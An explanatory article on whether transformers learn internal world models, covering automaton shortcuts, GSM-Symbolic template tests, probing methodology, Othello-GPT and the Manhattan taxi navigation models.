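The shortcut treats each input as a function from states to states. On the three-intersection map, E takes A to B and N takes B to C, so "E, then N" takes A to C. One layer can combine neighbouring inputs into pairs, the next can combine the pairs into fours, and so on, so seven rounds are enough for 128 inputs. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can reproduce any finite automaton exactly in this way, with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

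Many automata need even less. A single layer is enough for parity, the task of reporting whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, because it can count the 1s and then look up the answer for that count. Two layers are enough to track someone who moves left and right along a corridor and stays put on walking into a wall, however long the corridor and the sequence are. The network finds the last time the person was at a wall and adds up the moves since then. Liu and colleagues found activity that matched this method in a trained model, though they don't claim to know how their models work in general.

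In tests on 19 automata with sequences of 100 inputs, the best of 20 training runs for each automaton reached over 99% accuracy. The models can't have been lookup tables, because even with only two possible inputs there are about 10^30 such sequences, and the models trained on at most a million.

The parity model's accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s in the sequences. During training, 0s and 1s were equally common, so about 99.8% of full-length sequences had between 35 and 65 ones, and only about one in 1.8 billion had 80 or more. We would expect this drop if the model counted the 1s and then looked up whether the total was odd or even in a memorised list that covered only the counts it had seen. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those used in training.

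A recurrent network, an older design that updates a summary after each input, got everything right under the same changes. A transformer did too, after Liu and colleagues trained it to write out the states as it went and to focus on recent ones.

The parity task has only two states, odd and even. A model that counts the ones represents histories with 48 and 50 ones differently, even though both lead to the even state. Its outputs would not reveal this as long as both counts had appeared in its training data.

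It is unclear how common such methods are outside these experiments. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) extends the results to automata with numerical weights, but leaves open whether models trained on practical tasks use anything similar. Two other small models may also rely on methods that work only in a limited range of cases. Researchers found a collection of heuristics in an Othello model, and an orbit model implies different force laws for different data.

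### Changing names and numbers

Researchers often use templates to keep models from relying on memorised questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They tested 25 language models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and o1-preview.

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was towards the high end of its scores on the 50 new sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original problems may have been in the models' training data. New numbers lowered scores more than new names did. For some models, including GPT-4o, the drop from the original problems to the new sets was negligible.

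They also found that scores varied between sets. For Gemma2-9B, the best and worst sets differed by more than 12 percentage points. They take this variation as a sign of fragile reasoning because every version of a problem requires the same steps, but chance alone could explain a gap of that size. A model with an independent 85% chance of solving each problem would typically show a gap of about 16 points between its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 problems.

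Changing the numbers in a problem stops a model from relying on a memorised answer, but it could still use a memorised formula. For example, one problem prices a phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A model that recognised the problem could apply the same formula to every version, even if it couldn't work out the formula from a new description. The templates are also public, so developers could train a model on thousands of versions, much as McCoy and colleagues did with HANS.

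Adding a clause to the problem is a stronger test because it changes the formula. In the phone example, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a lower price after 25 minutes and then a discount on large bills, which changed the cost of a 60-minute call from $31 to $24 and then to $18. Accuracy fell for all the models with each added clause. They argue that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps rose, but note that a new clause doesn't always add exactly one step.

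Later benchmarks vary the method. *GSM-SEM* (2026) changes a problem's meaning but keeps its final answer. This avoids having to work out new answers, but a model that had memorised the original answer might benefit. *LPDS* (2026) adds names and objects to the GSM-Symbolic templates and keeps the number ranges. According to *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), one earlier multilingual benchmark has "symbolic" in its name but uses translated questions with fixed wording, so it is as easy to memorise as the original.

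In 2025 and 2026, models still scored lower on templated tests than on ordinary ones, at least among smaller models. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports that every model it tested did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) found the same for three open models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. These models scored 69% to 71% on GSM-Symbolic after standard training on worked solutions, and 78% to 80% after training that focused on the logical relationships between quantities. The largest models of 2026 seem to have no published GSM-Symbolic scores, so these results are weak evidence about them.

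Ojewale and colleagues report larger drops, of 24% in English, 17% in French and 18% in Spanish, when they compared an existing multilingual benchmark with translated GSM-Symbolic templates. These figures are hard to interpret because the two tests use different problems. The six models' English scores also covered almost the same range on both tests, 44% to 86% on the existing benchmark and 49% to 87% on the templates.

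### Exact methods and harder questions

A method that skips steps can still be a good one. The solutions that Liu and colleagues construct give the exact answer for every sequence up to a given length. Someone who needed only sequences up to that length would have no reason to prefer a slower, step-by-step method. Counting the 1s is also a good way to work out parity, and it failed in the experiments only because the models apparently hadn't learned which of the less familiar counts were odd.

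Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" for any solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the sequence length, whether or not it ever fails. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut when it transfers poorly to new conditions, though they accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". For example, recognising cows by the grass around them works for photographs of pastures but fails for cows on a beach. Whether that matters depends on where people will use the system, so anyone who calls a rule a shortcut in this sense should say which new conditions it ought to handle.

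A lower score on altered questions is also weak evidence of a shortcut if the new questions are harder. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reanalysed GSM-Symbolic with 20 of the original open models, using a statistical model that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only 8 models showed a statistically significant change between the original problems and the new versions. They also found that the new versions contain larger numbers on average, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to match the original ranges.

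For five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant with any of four other prompt formats, which included rewording the worked examples and asking for Python code. Accounting for the size of the numbers removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. The original results therefore can't support a general conclusion about how language models reason. The models without a significant change may still have used shortcuts, because with only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points could easily fail to reach significance.

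Altered questions can also be misleading. In one by Mirzadeh and colleagues, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Questions of this kind reduced the accuracy of one small model, Phi-3-mini, by more than 65%. School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so it might be reasonable for a model to treat the five as relevant. But when Mirzadeh and colleagues first showed models eight solved problems with irrelevant details, Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Unfamiliarity with such details therefore probably doesn't fully explain these two small models' errors.

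The word-overlap study separates difficulty from shortcuts better, by comparing BERT with people. McCoy and colleagues gave some of the HANS pairs to people recruited online, who got 76% right. The same population got 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is harder for people too. But their accuracy on HANS was almost the same whether the first sentence implied the second (75%) or not (77%), while BERT got at least 95% of the first kind right and at most 16% of the second. The word-overlap rule predicts this gap, which greater difficulty alone wouldn't explain.

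## What probes of a model's activations can and cannot show

A transformer that counts the 1s in a sequence and one that only tracks whether the number of 1s is odd or even can give the same answers on every familiar input. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at the models' activations. They usually train a probe, a small predictor that reads a property, such as the current state, from those activations.

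Many of the best-known probing results on world models use the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so working out the position from a list of moves takes some calculation.

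Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained small transformers called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. Each token names one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and the models never saw a board. The synthetic model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and the championship model learned from about 112,000 games between human experts. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic model and 5.17% of the time for the championship model.

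Memorised games can't explain these scores. Li, Hopkins and colleagues removed every game with a particular opening move from the synthetic training data, and the resulting model still had an error rate of 0.02% on games it couldn't have seen.

### Training and scoring a probe

To build a probe, researchers run the trained model on many games and save its activations at one layer after each move. They label each set of activations with the true board, which they can calculate from the moves. They train the probe on most of these pairs and test it on the rest, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

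A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. Each layer of Othello-GPT produces 512 numbers per move, and a square can be black, white or empty, so the probe needs 3 × 512 weights for each square. A nonlinear probe adds a small layer of artificial neurons, which lets it detect combinations that no weighted sum can. The table gives the share of squares that each probe got wrong at its best layer.

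| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship model | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic model | 20.4% | 1.7% |

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, stresses that a probe's score means little without a comparison. Always answering "empty" would give an error rate of 47% here, so even the probes of the random network seem to do well. That network has learned nothing, but its activations still carry some information about the input moves. The linear probes of the trained models did only slightly better. Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

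### When the probe learns the task

A probe can score well because the probe itself has learned to work out the answer. If the activations preserve the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes that predicted a word's part of speech, out of 45 possible labels, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. Because the labels were random, a probe could succeed only by memorising which label went with which word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

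| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the largest could learn arbitrary labels nearly as well, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise their labels.

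Other researchers have criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but always has the same label in the control task. The best strategy is pure memorisation, which makes the task quite unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random labels, even though other tests suggested that the probe learned little by itself. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

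*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) estimates the length of the message needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. This length depends on the probe's complexity as well as its accuracy, so a probe that has to memorise a long list of words needs a longer message than one that uses a simple rule.

A control task also has to match whatever the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether activations from a model's chain of thought would work when transplanted, testing Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could predict well from position alone. To check for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real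 probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

For Othello, the random network provides a similar check. If the nonlinear probe had been working out the board from the moves by itself, it should also have done so on the random network, provided the random activations preserved the moves well enough. It barely improved on the linear probe there, so its 1.7% error rate on the synthetic model probably reflects something the model had learned.

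### When the input or output already contains the state

Some parts of an Othello board are easy to read from the list of moves. Discs never leave the board, so a square outside the centre is occupied once it appears in that list. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that a linear probe could tell occupied squares from empty ones with 98.9% accuracy partway through the synthetic model's first layer. That accuracy isn't evidence that the model has learned much about Othello.

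Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model requires a simple function g that reads the state from the activations f₁(x). They call a world model "learned" only if no comparably simple function h of the input satisfies h(x) = g(f₁(x)). If simple means linear, which squares are occupied fails this condition. The colours of the discs can pass, because they depend nonlinearly on the moves.

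A probe that finds a system's full state in a network's activations may have found something that was already in the input, even if the input doesn't list every part of it. For example, a pendulum's state consists of its angle and its speed. If the input lists only angles, the difference between two successive angles still gives the speed approximately. More generally, Takens's theorem shows that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct a system whose state has n dimensions.

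Researchers have found that the activations of large language models contain linear maps of where places are in the world. But Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that simple counts of which words occur together already contain rough linear models of geography. We would need to know how much the network's map adds to these counts before we could call it learned.

Their second condition is that a world model be "emergent", meaning that no simple function of the output reveals it. If developers train a network to report whether a review is positive, its activations will unsurprisingly contain that information. Zhang and colleagues trained their transformers to write down the state after every step, so those transformers fail this condition. Othello-GPT only predicts moves, which don't directly reveal the colours of the discs.

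### Black and white, or mine and yours

Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT does represent the board linearly. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained probes to classify each disc as black or white. Nanda and colleagues instead trained theirs to classify each disc as the current player's ("mine") or the opponent's ("yours"). On the same model, trained on synthetic games, this change raised the best linear probe's accuracy from 75.0% to 99.6%, above the 98.7% of the best nonlinear probe for black and white.

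To see why the labels matter so much, suppose one activation is +1 when the disc on a square belongs to the current player and −1 when it belongs to the opponent.

| Current player | Disc on the square | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 |
| White | White | +1 |

A linear probe for "mine" only has to check the activation's sign. But a black disc produces +1 in one row and −1 in another, and so does a white disc, so the sign doesn't reveal the disc's color. Adding a second activation that marks the current player wouldn't help a linear probe, because no weighted sum of the two activations separates the black rows from the white ones. A nonlinear probe can separate them by, in effect, multiplying the two activations.

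A probe's failure is weak evidence that a model lacks a representation, since the researchers may have used the wrong labels. If we allow only linear functions, Othello-GPT has a world model by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition when we describe the board as "mine" and "yours", but not when we describe it as "black" and "white", though both descriptions are equally accurate. More broadly, Belinkov points out that a probe can find only the properties that someone has thought to look for.

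Nanda and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a network that calculates gravity. If one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between two objects, we could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity that appears in Newton's law.

### Information that the model does not use

A probe can find information that the model does not use in its predictions, which Belinkov considers a main limitation of probing. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine activations with two parts, Z₁ and Z₂. Z₁ contains a perfect world model, but the rest of the network uses only Z₂. A probe would find the world model, although deleting it would not change the model's predictions.

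Experiments suggest that probes can find information a model doesn't use. Belinkov describes work by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which some property of the sentences never varied and so couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to read that property from the models' activations. McCoy and colleagues suspected that BERT, too, represented information about subjects and objects without using it for its task.

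To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers use causal interventions, in which they edit the activations and check whether the output changes as they would expect if the model used that representation. Elazar and colleagues did this by removing a property from the activations. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, deleted the information the probe relied on, and repeated the process with new probes. Removing a property that probes could predict accurately didn't necessarily make the model's own predictions much worse.

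Researchers can also change a property instead of removing it. In another experiment that Belinkov describes, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe that detects whether a subject is singular or plural to adjust a language model's activations. This had little effect on the model's predictions in general, but it improved them on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. The model apparently used the information the probe had found.

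Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore add a third condition, that a world model must be "causal". In the strongest version, which they call causally complete, the world model determines the entire output. If f₂ is the part of the network that turns activations z into output, there must be a function φ₂ such that φ₂(g(z)) = f₂(z). They think this is possible for small networks trained on artificial tasks, but unlikely for ChatGPT.

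The weaker version requires the world model to determine only some aspect of the output, such as its tone. One example is a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which researchers found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was positive. The network wrote negative text when they fixed the neuron at 0 and positive text when they fixed it at 1. The neuron influenced the tone but didn't determine which character came next.

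### Editing the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues used their nonlinear probe to edit Othello-GPT's activations. They gave the model part of a game, picked a disc and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as the other colour. They then let the model continue its calculation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the model's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

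The test used 1,000 boards that could occur in a real game and 1,000 that couldn't. Without the edit, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors for the first group and 2.59 for the second, because they still fitted the original board. The edit reduced these averages to 0.12 and 0.06. The impossible boards are especially good evidence because no sequence of legal moves leads to them, so the model couldn't have memorised what to do there. Its predictions still followed the rules.

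The edit is much simpler when the labels are "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer to push a disc towards "mine" or "yours". This left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. They also erased discs by pushing their squares towards "empty", which left 0.02 errors.

When Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed a disc in the model's representation of the board at one layer, the next layer sometimes changed it back, so they had to repeat the edit through the rest of the network. Unedited earlier activations still contain the original board, and later layers can read them. An edit with no effect therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores the representation, because later layers may have restored the disc from another copy.

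Li, Hopkins and colleagues also edited one square at a time in both models and measured how much each edit affected a predicted move. In the synthetic model, the squares that mattered were nearly always those that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the championship model, which makes sense because experts choose moves for strategic reasons.

The evidence above comes from one transformer design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways, with up to 99% accuracy by a method that doesn't rely on labelled examples. The original result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one design, though these models were also trained specifically on Othello.

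### Different ways to track the same state

A model's internal representation of the board may explain only part of its behaviour, even if the model uses it. If Othello-GPT always computed the board before choosing a move, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this at every layer, using their probes to read the board and the model's own output step to read the moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game.

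They suggest that the model may use simpler rules late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. For example, it might check that a square is empty and that it is on the border or has certain discs around it. But the model still used the board in the second half of the game, where edits reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg interpret this and related research as evidence that Othello-GPT combines a world model with brittle rules of thumb. They suspect that many networks do the same. The probe's 99.6% accuracy and the successful edits are compatible with this, because both could occur even if the model's moves also depend on rules of thumb.

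A probe that can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations doesn't show how the model calculated it. A person would probably start with the opening position and update it after each move. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't carry out up to 60 updates in sequence each time it predicts a move. Nanda and colleagues found that the activations encode which discs the latest move flipped, but they couldn't explain how the model uses this to work out the board.

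Zhang and colleagues' transformers appear to work step by step, because they can write down each state and read it back. To find out which components mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran a model on two inputs that led to different states, copied one component's activations from the second run into the first, and measured how far this shifted the answer towards the second state. The most important components at the end of the calculation were groups of neurons in the last few layers. In the final layer, the researchers could match 90% of these neurons to particular states. A typical neuron became active for the combinations of previous state and new input that led to its state.

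A probe for the final state could work just as well on the shortcut models of Liu and colleagues, even though those models would fail in different conditions.

### Two Othello models

Vafa and colleagues applied their compression and distinction metrics to both Othello models. These metrics use a model's outputs to test whether it treats histories alike exactly when they lead to the same state. They also forced the models to make random legal moves and checked whether the models' remaining moves were legal. The table combines their results with those of Li, Hopkins and colleagues.

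| | Championship model | Synthetic model |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal top predictions | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Squares the best nonlinear probe got wrong | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Legal games without detours | 100% | 100% |
| Legal games, 1% chance of a detour per move | 66% | 99% |
| Legal games, 10% chance of a detour per move | 5% | 97% |

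On the earlier tests, both models did far better than an untrained network, but the championship model's top prediction was illegal about 500 times as often as the synthetic model's. Vafa and colleagues write that the two models scored similarly on these tests, which is true only in comparison with the untrained network. The probe results also differ more than they seem to, because they are averages over single squares. If errors were independent, the probe would read all 64 squares correctly on about 33% of the synthetic model's boards but only 0.2% of the championship model's. Errors probably cluster on difficult boards, so the true shares may well be higher.

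Neither of the earlier tests gave reason to expect such a collapse. With a 1% chance of a detour at each of 60 moves, about 45% of games would contain at least one. The championship model failed in 34% of games, so detours apparently led to an illegal move in about three-quarters of the games that had them.

The compression score of zero may overstate the problem. The championship model learned to predict expert moves, so it could give a legal but terrible move a probability below 1%, which the metric would count as a rejection. Vafa and colleagues also took their test positions from random games, which are very unlike expert play. The detour results don't depend on a threshold, but detours also lead to unfamiliar positions. These results show that the championship model doesn't play legally outside expert games, but they don't show whether it stops representing the board correctly there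 or still represents it and predicts the wrong moves.

### What probes and outputs each add

A probe could help answer that question. Researchers could run the championship model past a detour and check whether a probe could still read the correct board from its activations, much as Beckmann and colleagues checked for the correct intersection in a taxi model that had failed the compression test. Outputs alone could not locate the error. They also could not have shown how Othello-GPT responds to an impossible board, because no sequence of legal moves produces one.

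Probes can also distinguish models that behave identically on the available tests, such as two parity models that use different methods. But probing requires access to the activations, which outside researchers don't have for many commercial models.

Testing a model's outputs doesn't require guessing how it encodes the state. We can check whether the synthetic model predicts the same moves after two histories without knowing whether its activations describe the board as black and white or as mine and yours. Output tests can also check whether the model applies the rules correctly over several moves. The Othello probes decoded only the current board, and the editing experiments checked only the next move, so a model could pass both and still update the board wrongly a few moves later. A test with longer continuations might detect this.

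## The Manhattan taxi experiment and its re-examination

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues judged the taxi models by their outputs and concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations of one of these models and reported that it contains an accurate map but sometimes loses track of its position on that map. The two groups largely agree about how the models behave but disagree about what the errors imply.

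### Three sets of routes

Vafa and colleagues began with 15 million New York taxi rides from early 2014. The records show where each ride began and ended but not which streets the driver took, so the researchers had to construct the routes. They matched both ends of each Manhattan ride to the nearest of 4,580 intersections in a graph with 9,846 streets. Each street in the graph runs in one direction, so a two-way street counts as two. At least half of the intersections have no more than two exits.

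| Training routes | How they were made | Number of routes | Tokens | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | The shortest route between the two ends of each ride | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89 million weights, 12 layers |
| Noisy shortest paths | The same, after lengthening streets at random to imitate traffic, in 50 different ways | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion weights, 48 layers |
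| Random walks | Random turns from a random starting point | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion weights, 48 layers |

The random walks don't use the taxi records. Each walk has a random length of up to 100, and its destination is where it stops. All three models follow the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

No origin-destination pair appeared in both the training and test data, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating whole rides. On new pairs, between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were valid, meaning they used only real streets and ended at the destination. For the shortest-path model, 97% of routes were the shortest possible. Anyone who judged the models by this task would have rated them very highly.

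### Scores on old and new tests

The next table compares two existing tests with the compression and distinction metrics. The current-state probe is a linear probe of the model's last layer. Its score is the share of moments at which it identifies the correct intersection.

| Model | Next-token test | Current-state probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
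| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The three trained models score almost the same on the existing tests but clearly differ on the new metrics. The random-walk model almost always distinguishes between different states, but for half of the states it fails to treat equivalent histories alike.

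The models' exact compression scores changed between versions of the paper, though their ranking stayed the same. In the first version of *Evaluating the World Model Implicit* (2024), the random-walk model scored 0.68 instead of 0.50, and the shortest-path model scored 0.19 instead of 0.10.

As with the championship Othello model, some of the low scores for the models trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths may arise because the models give legal but unhelpful turns a probability below the 1% threshold. But the threshold doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Vafa and colleagues tried thresholds from 10% down to one in a million, and distinction recall stayed below 0.35 for both models.

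### Drawing a map from the routes

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map that each model's routes implied. They picked 6,400 random pairs of intersections, had the model generate a route for each pair, and fed the routes to an algorithm that started with the real intersections but no streets. The algorithm follows each route turn by turn:

- If it has already drawn a street that leaves the current intersection in the stated direction, it follows that street.
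- If it hasn't, but the real map has such a street, it draws the real one.
- If no such street exists, it draws a false one to some intersection nearby. It chooses the one that lets it follow the rest of the route for as long as possible.

For the published maps, the algorithm could draw at most four streets out of any intersection, and none longer than half a mile. It favours the model by drawing false streets only when real ones don't fit the model's routes. Even so, the map for the random-walk model contained streets labelled northwest that run east, and many streets that could exist only as flyovers above others.

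A model with a perfect map might still make occasional mistakes when it writes out a route. To check whether such mistakes could explain the result, Vafa and colleagues took legal routes and changed one direction at random in 20% of them, matching the share of invalid routes from the random-walk model. The map drawn from these altered routes was much closer to the real one than the map drawn from the model's routes.

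This control rules out isolated mistakes, but not a model that represents the map correctly and loses track of the taxi's position. If only one direction in a legal route is wrong, the later directions still fit the original streets, so the algorithm can repair the route with a false street to the intersection where the taxi should have gone. If the model instead has the wrong position, its later directions may fit a different part of the city, and the algorithm then has to draw a street to a place where those directions can be followed.

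False streets can also prevent the algorithm from fitting later routes, because it never removes them. It failed to fit 31% of the random-walk model's routes, although only about 20% were invalid, so some valid routes must have failed because of false streets drawn earlier. The drawn map could therefore look considerably worse than whatever the model uses to choose its turns.

The random pairs were also harder than those in the training data. A random walk often ends near its start, and Beckmann and colleagues found that the typical training ride ends only 9 moves from where it began, compared with 32 for the random pairs. Vafa and colleagues had anticipated this objection and drawn new maps from 50,000 routes between more typical pairs. These maps also looked incoherent, even though more than 95% of the routes were valid.

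### Detours

The detour test has more practical importance than the drawn maps. At each step, with a fixed probability, the software replaces the model's proposed turn with another legal turn, chosen either at random or because the model ranks it lowest. No streets close, and the software ensures that the taxi can still reach its destination within the length limit, so a model with an accurate map would have all the information it needs.

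The table gives the share of routes that were still valid. The first figure in each cell is for random detours and the second for lowest-ranked turns.

| Chance of a detour per turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% / 99% | 69% / 66% | 8% / 6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% / 96% | 52% / 64% | 3% / 4% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Random walks | 99% / 99% | 99% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 93% | 74% / 51% |

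A single forced detour was apparently enough to make almost any route from the shortest-path model invalid. The model's routes average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 32% of routes would contain at least one. The share of valid routes fell by about the same amount, 30 to 33 percentage points.

The random-walk model, by contrast, still completed every route when each turn had a 10% chance of a detour, which would mean about five detours in a 50-turn ride. It had trouble only when detours replaced most of its choices. Vafa and colleagues say all three models have incoherent world models, but their detour results already suggest that the random-walk model had learned much more than the other two.

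The 51% figure is also uncertain, because its margin of error implies a sample of only about 100 routes. The first version of the paper gave 66%, and Beckmann and colleagues later got 63% with the same code and 1,000 routes.

### The map inside the random-walk model

Beckmann and colleagues mainly studied the random-walk model. Their paper is a preprint, and there seems to be no published reply from Vafa and colleagues and no independent replication yet.

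They first looked for a representation of each intersection. They averaged the model's activations over many visits to an intersection, then subtracted the average over all intersections. This gave each intersection a "direction" in activation space, which is a list of 1,600 numbers. To read the taxi's position during a new ride, they checked which intersection's average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method identified the correct intersection 99.7% of the time, slightly better than a trained linear probe. For 99.6% of the intersections, it was correct on at least 90% of visits.

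To find out whether the model uses these directions, the researchers tried to change the taxi's location in the model's representation by editing its activations. They picked two intersections, X and T, that are each one move from the goal but need different moves to reach it. For example, the goal might be north of X and east of T. They drove the taxi to X, subtracted the direction for X from the activations, and added the direction for T. If the model uses these directions, it should now go east instead of north.

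With the edit, the model chose the right move for T in 93% of 200 such cases. It never did so without the edit, and it did so 8% of the time when the researchers used the directions of random intersections instead. In a larger test of 24,877 cases, the edit succeeded more than half the time for 94% of the intersections. The paper's most prominent figure, 99.3%, is the share of intersections for which the edit worked at least once, which is a much easier standard.

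A map also needs streets. The directions clearly encode which turns are legal, since passing them through the model's own output step gave exactly the right set of legal turns for 99.4% of intersections. But a model could know that a taxi can turn east from an intersection without knowing where it would end up. Beckmann and colleagues tested this second kind of knowledge in two ways:

- **Steering.** They added the direction for one intersection to the activations, gave the model a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew the most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%. There were 4,516 candidates.
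- **Probing.** They trained a separate linear probe for each of the eight moves to predict the next intersection from the activations during ordinary rides. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training.

The probing result may overstate what the model knows. The intersection directions also encode latitude and longitude quite precisely, so a probe for "east" might partly learn to shift any position one block to the east, a rule that would also work on new intersections. The steering test requires the model itself to produce the next intersection, but a smaller model that navigated better than this one placed the correct intersection in the top five for only 17.5% of streets. Beckmann and colleagues therefore treat success at steering as evidence that a model encodes streets, but don't treat failure as evidence that it doesn't. The evidence for streets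 is good, though weaker than the evidence for intersections.

### Keeping track of position and finding the way

Beckmann and colleagues found that the model mostly relies on its own earlier estimates of its position, though it could instead recompute its position at every step by starting at the origin and adding up all the turns. When they erased the position information from earlier steps, they could read the correct current intersection only 14.8% of the time, down from 99.8%. Restoring the six most recent positions raised this to 91.7%. Erasing information about past turns instead had almost no effect.

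To choose among the legal turns, the model uses what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a part of the activations that encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. They could read this direction with a typical error of 18 degrees. When they set the compass to a direction of their choice, the taxi went that way for the next 12 moves, again with a typical error of 18 degrees.

Removing the compass left more than 99% of the moves legal, so the taxi still followed real streets. But for destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that reached the goal fell from 94% to 23%.

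They also found a direction in the model's activations that controls how much the taxi wanders. Because the model learned from random walks, its successful routes were normally 3.7 times as long as necessary. Pushing the activations along this direction reduced that to 1.3 times, while the share of rides that ended at the goal fell only from 95% to 89%. Such direct routes would be hard to explain if the model had only stored fragments of its wandering training rides.

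### How a weak signal activates the wrong intersection

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns largely to the way the model stores its intersections, rather than to a poor map. The model has to represent more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a space with 1,600 dimensions, which has room for at most 1,600 directions at right angles to one another. Most of the variation between intersections lies in just 244 dimensions. The directions therefore overlap, which researchers call superposition. On average, an intersection's direction is 48 degrees from the nearest other direction.

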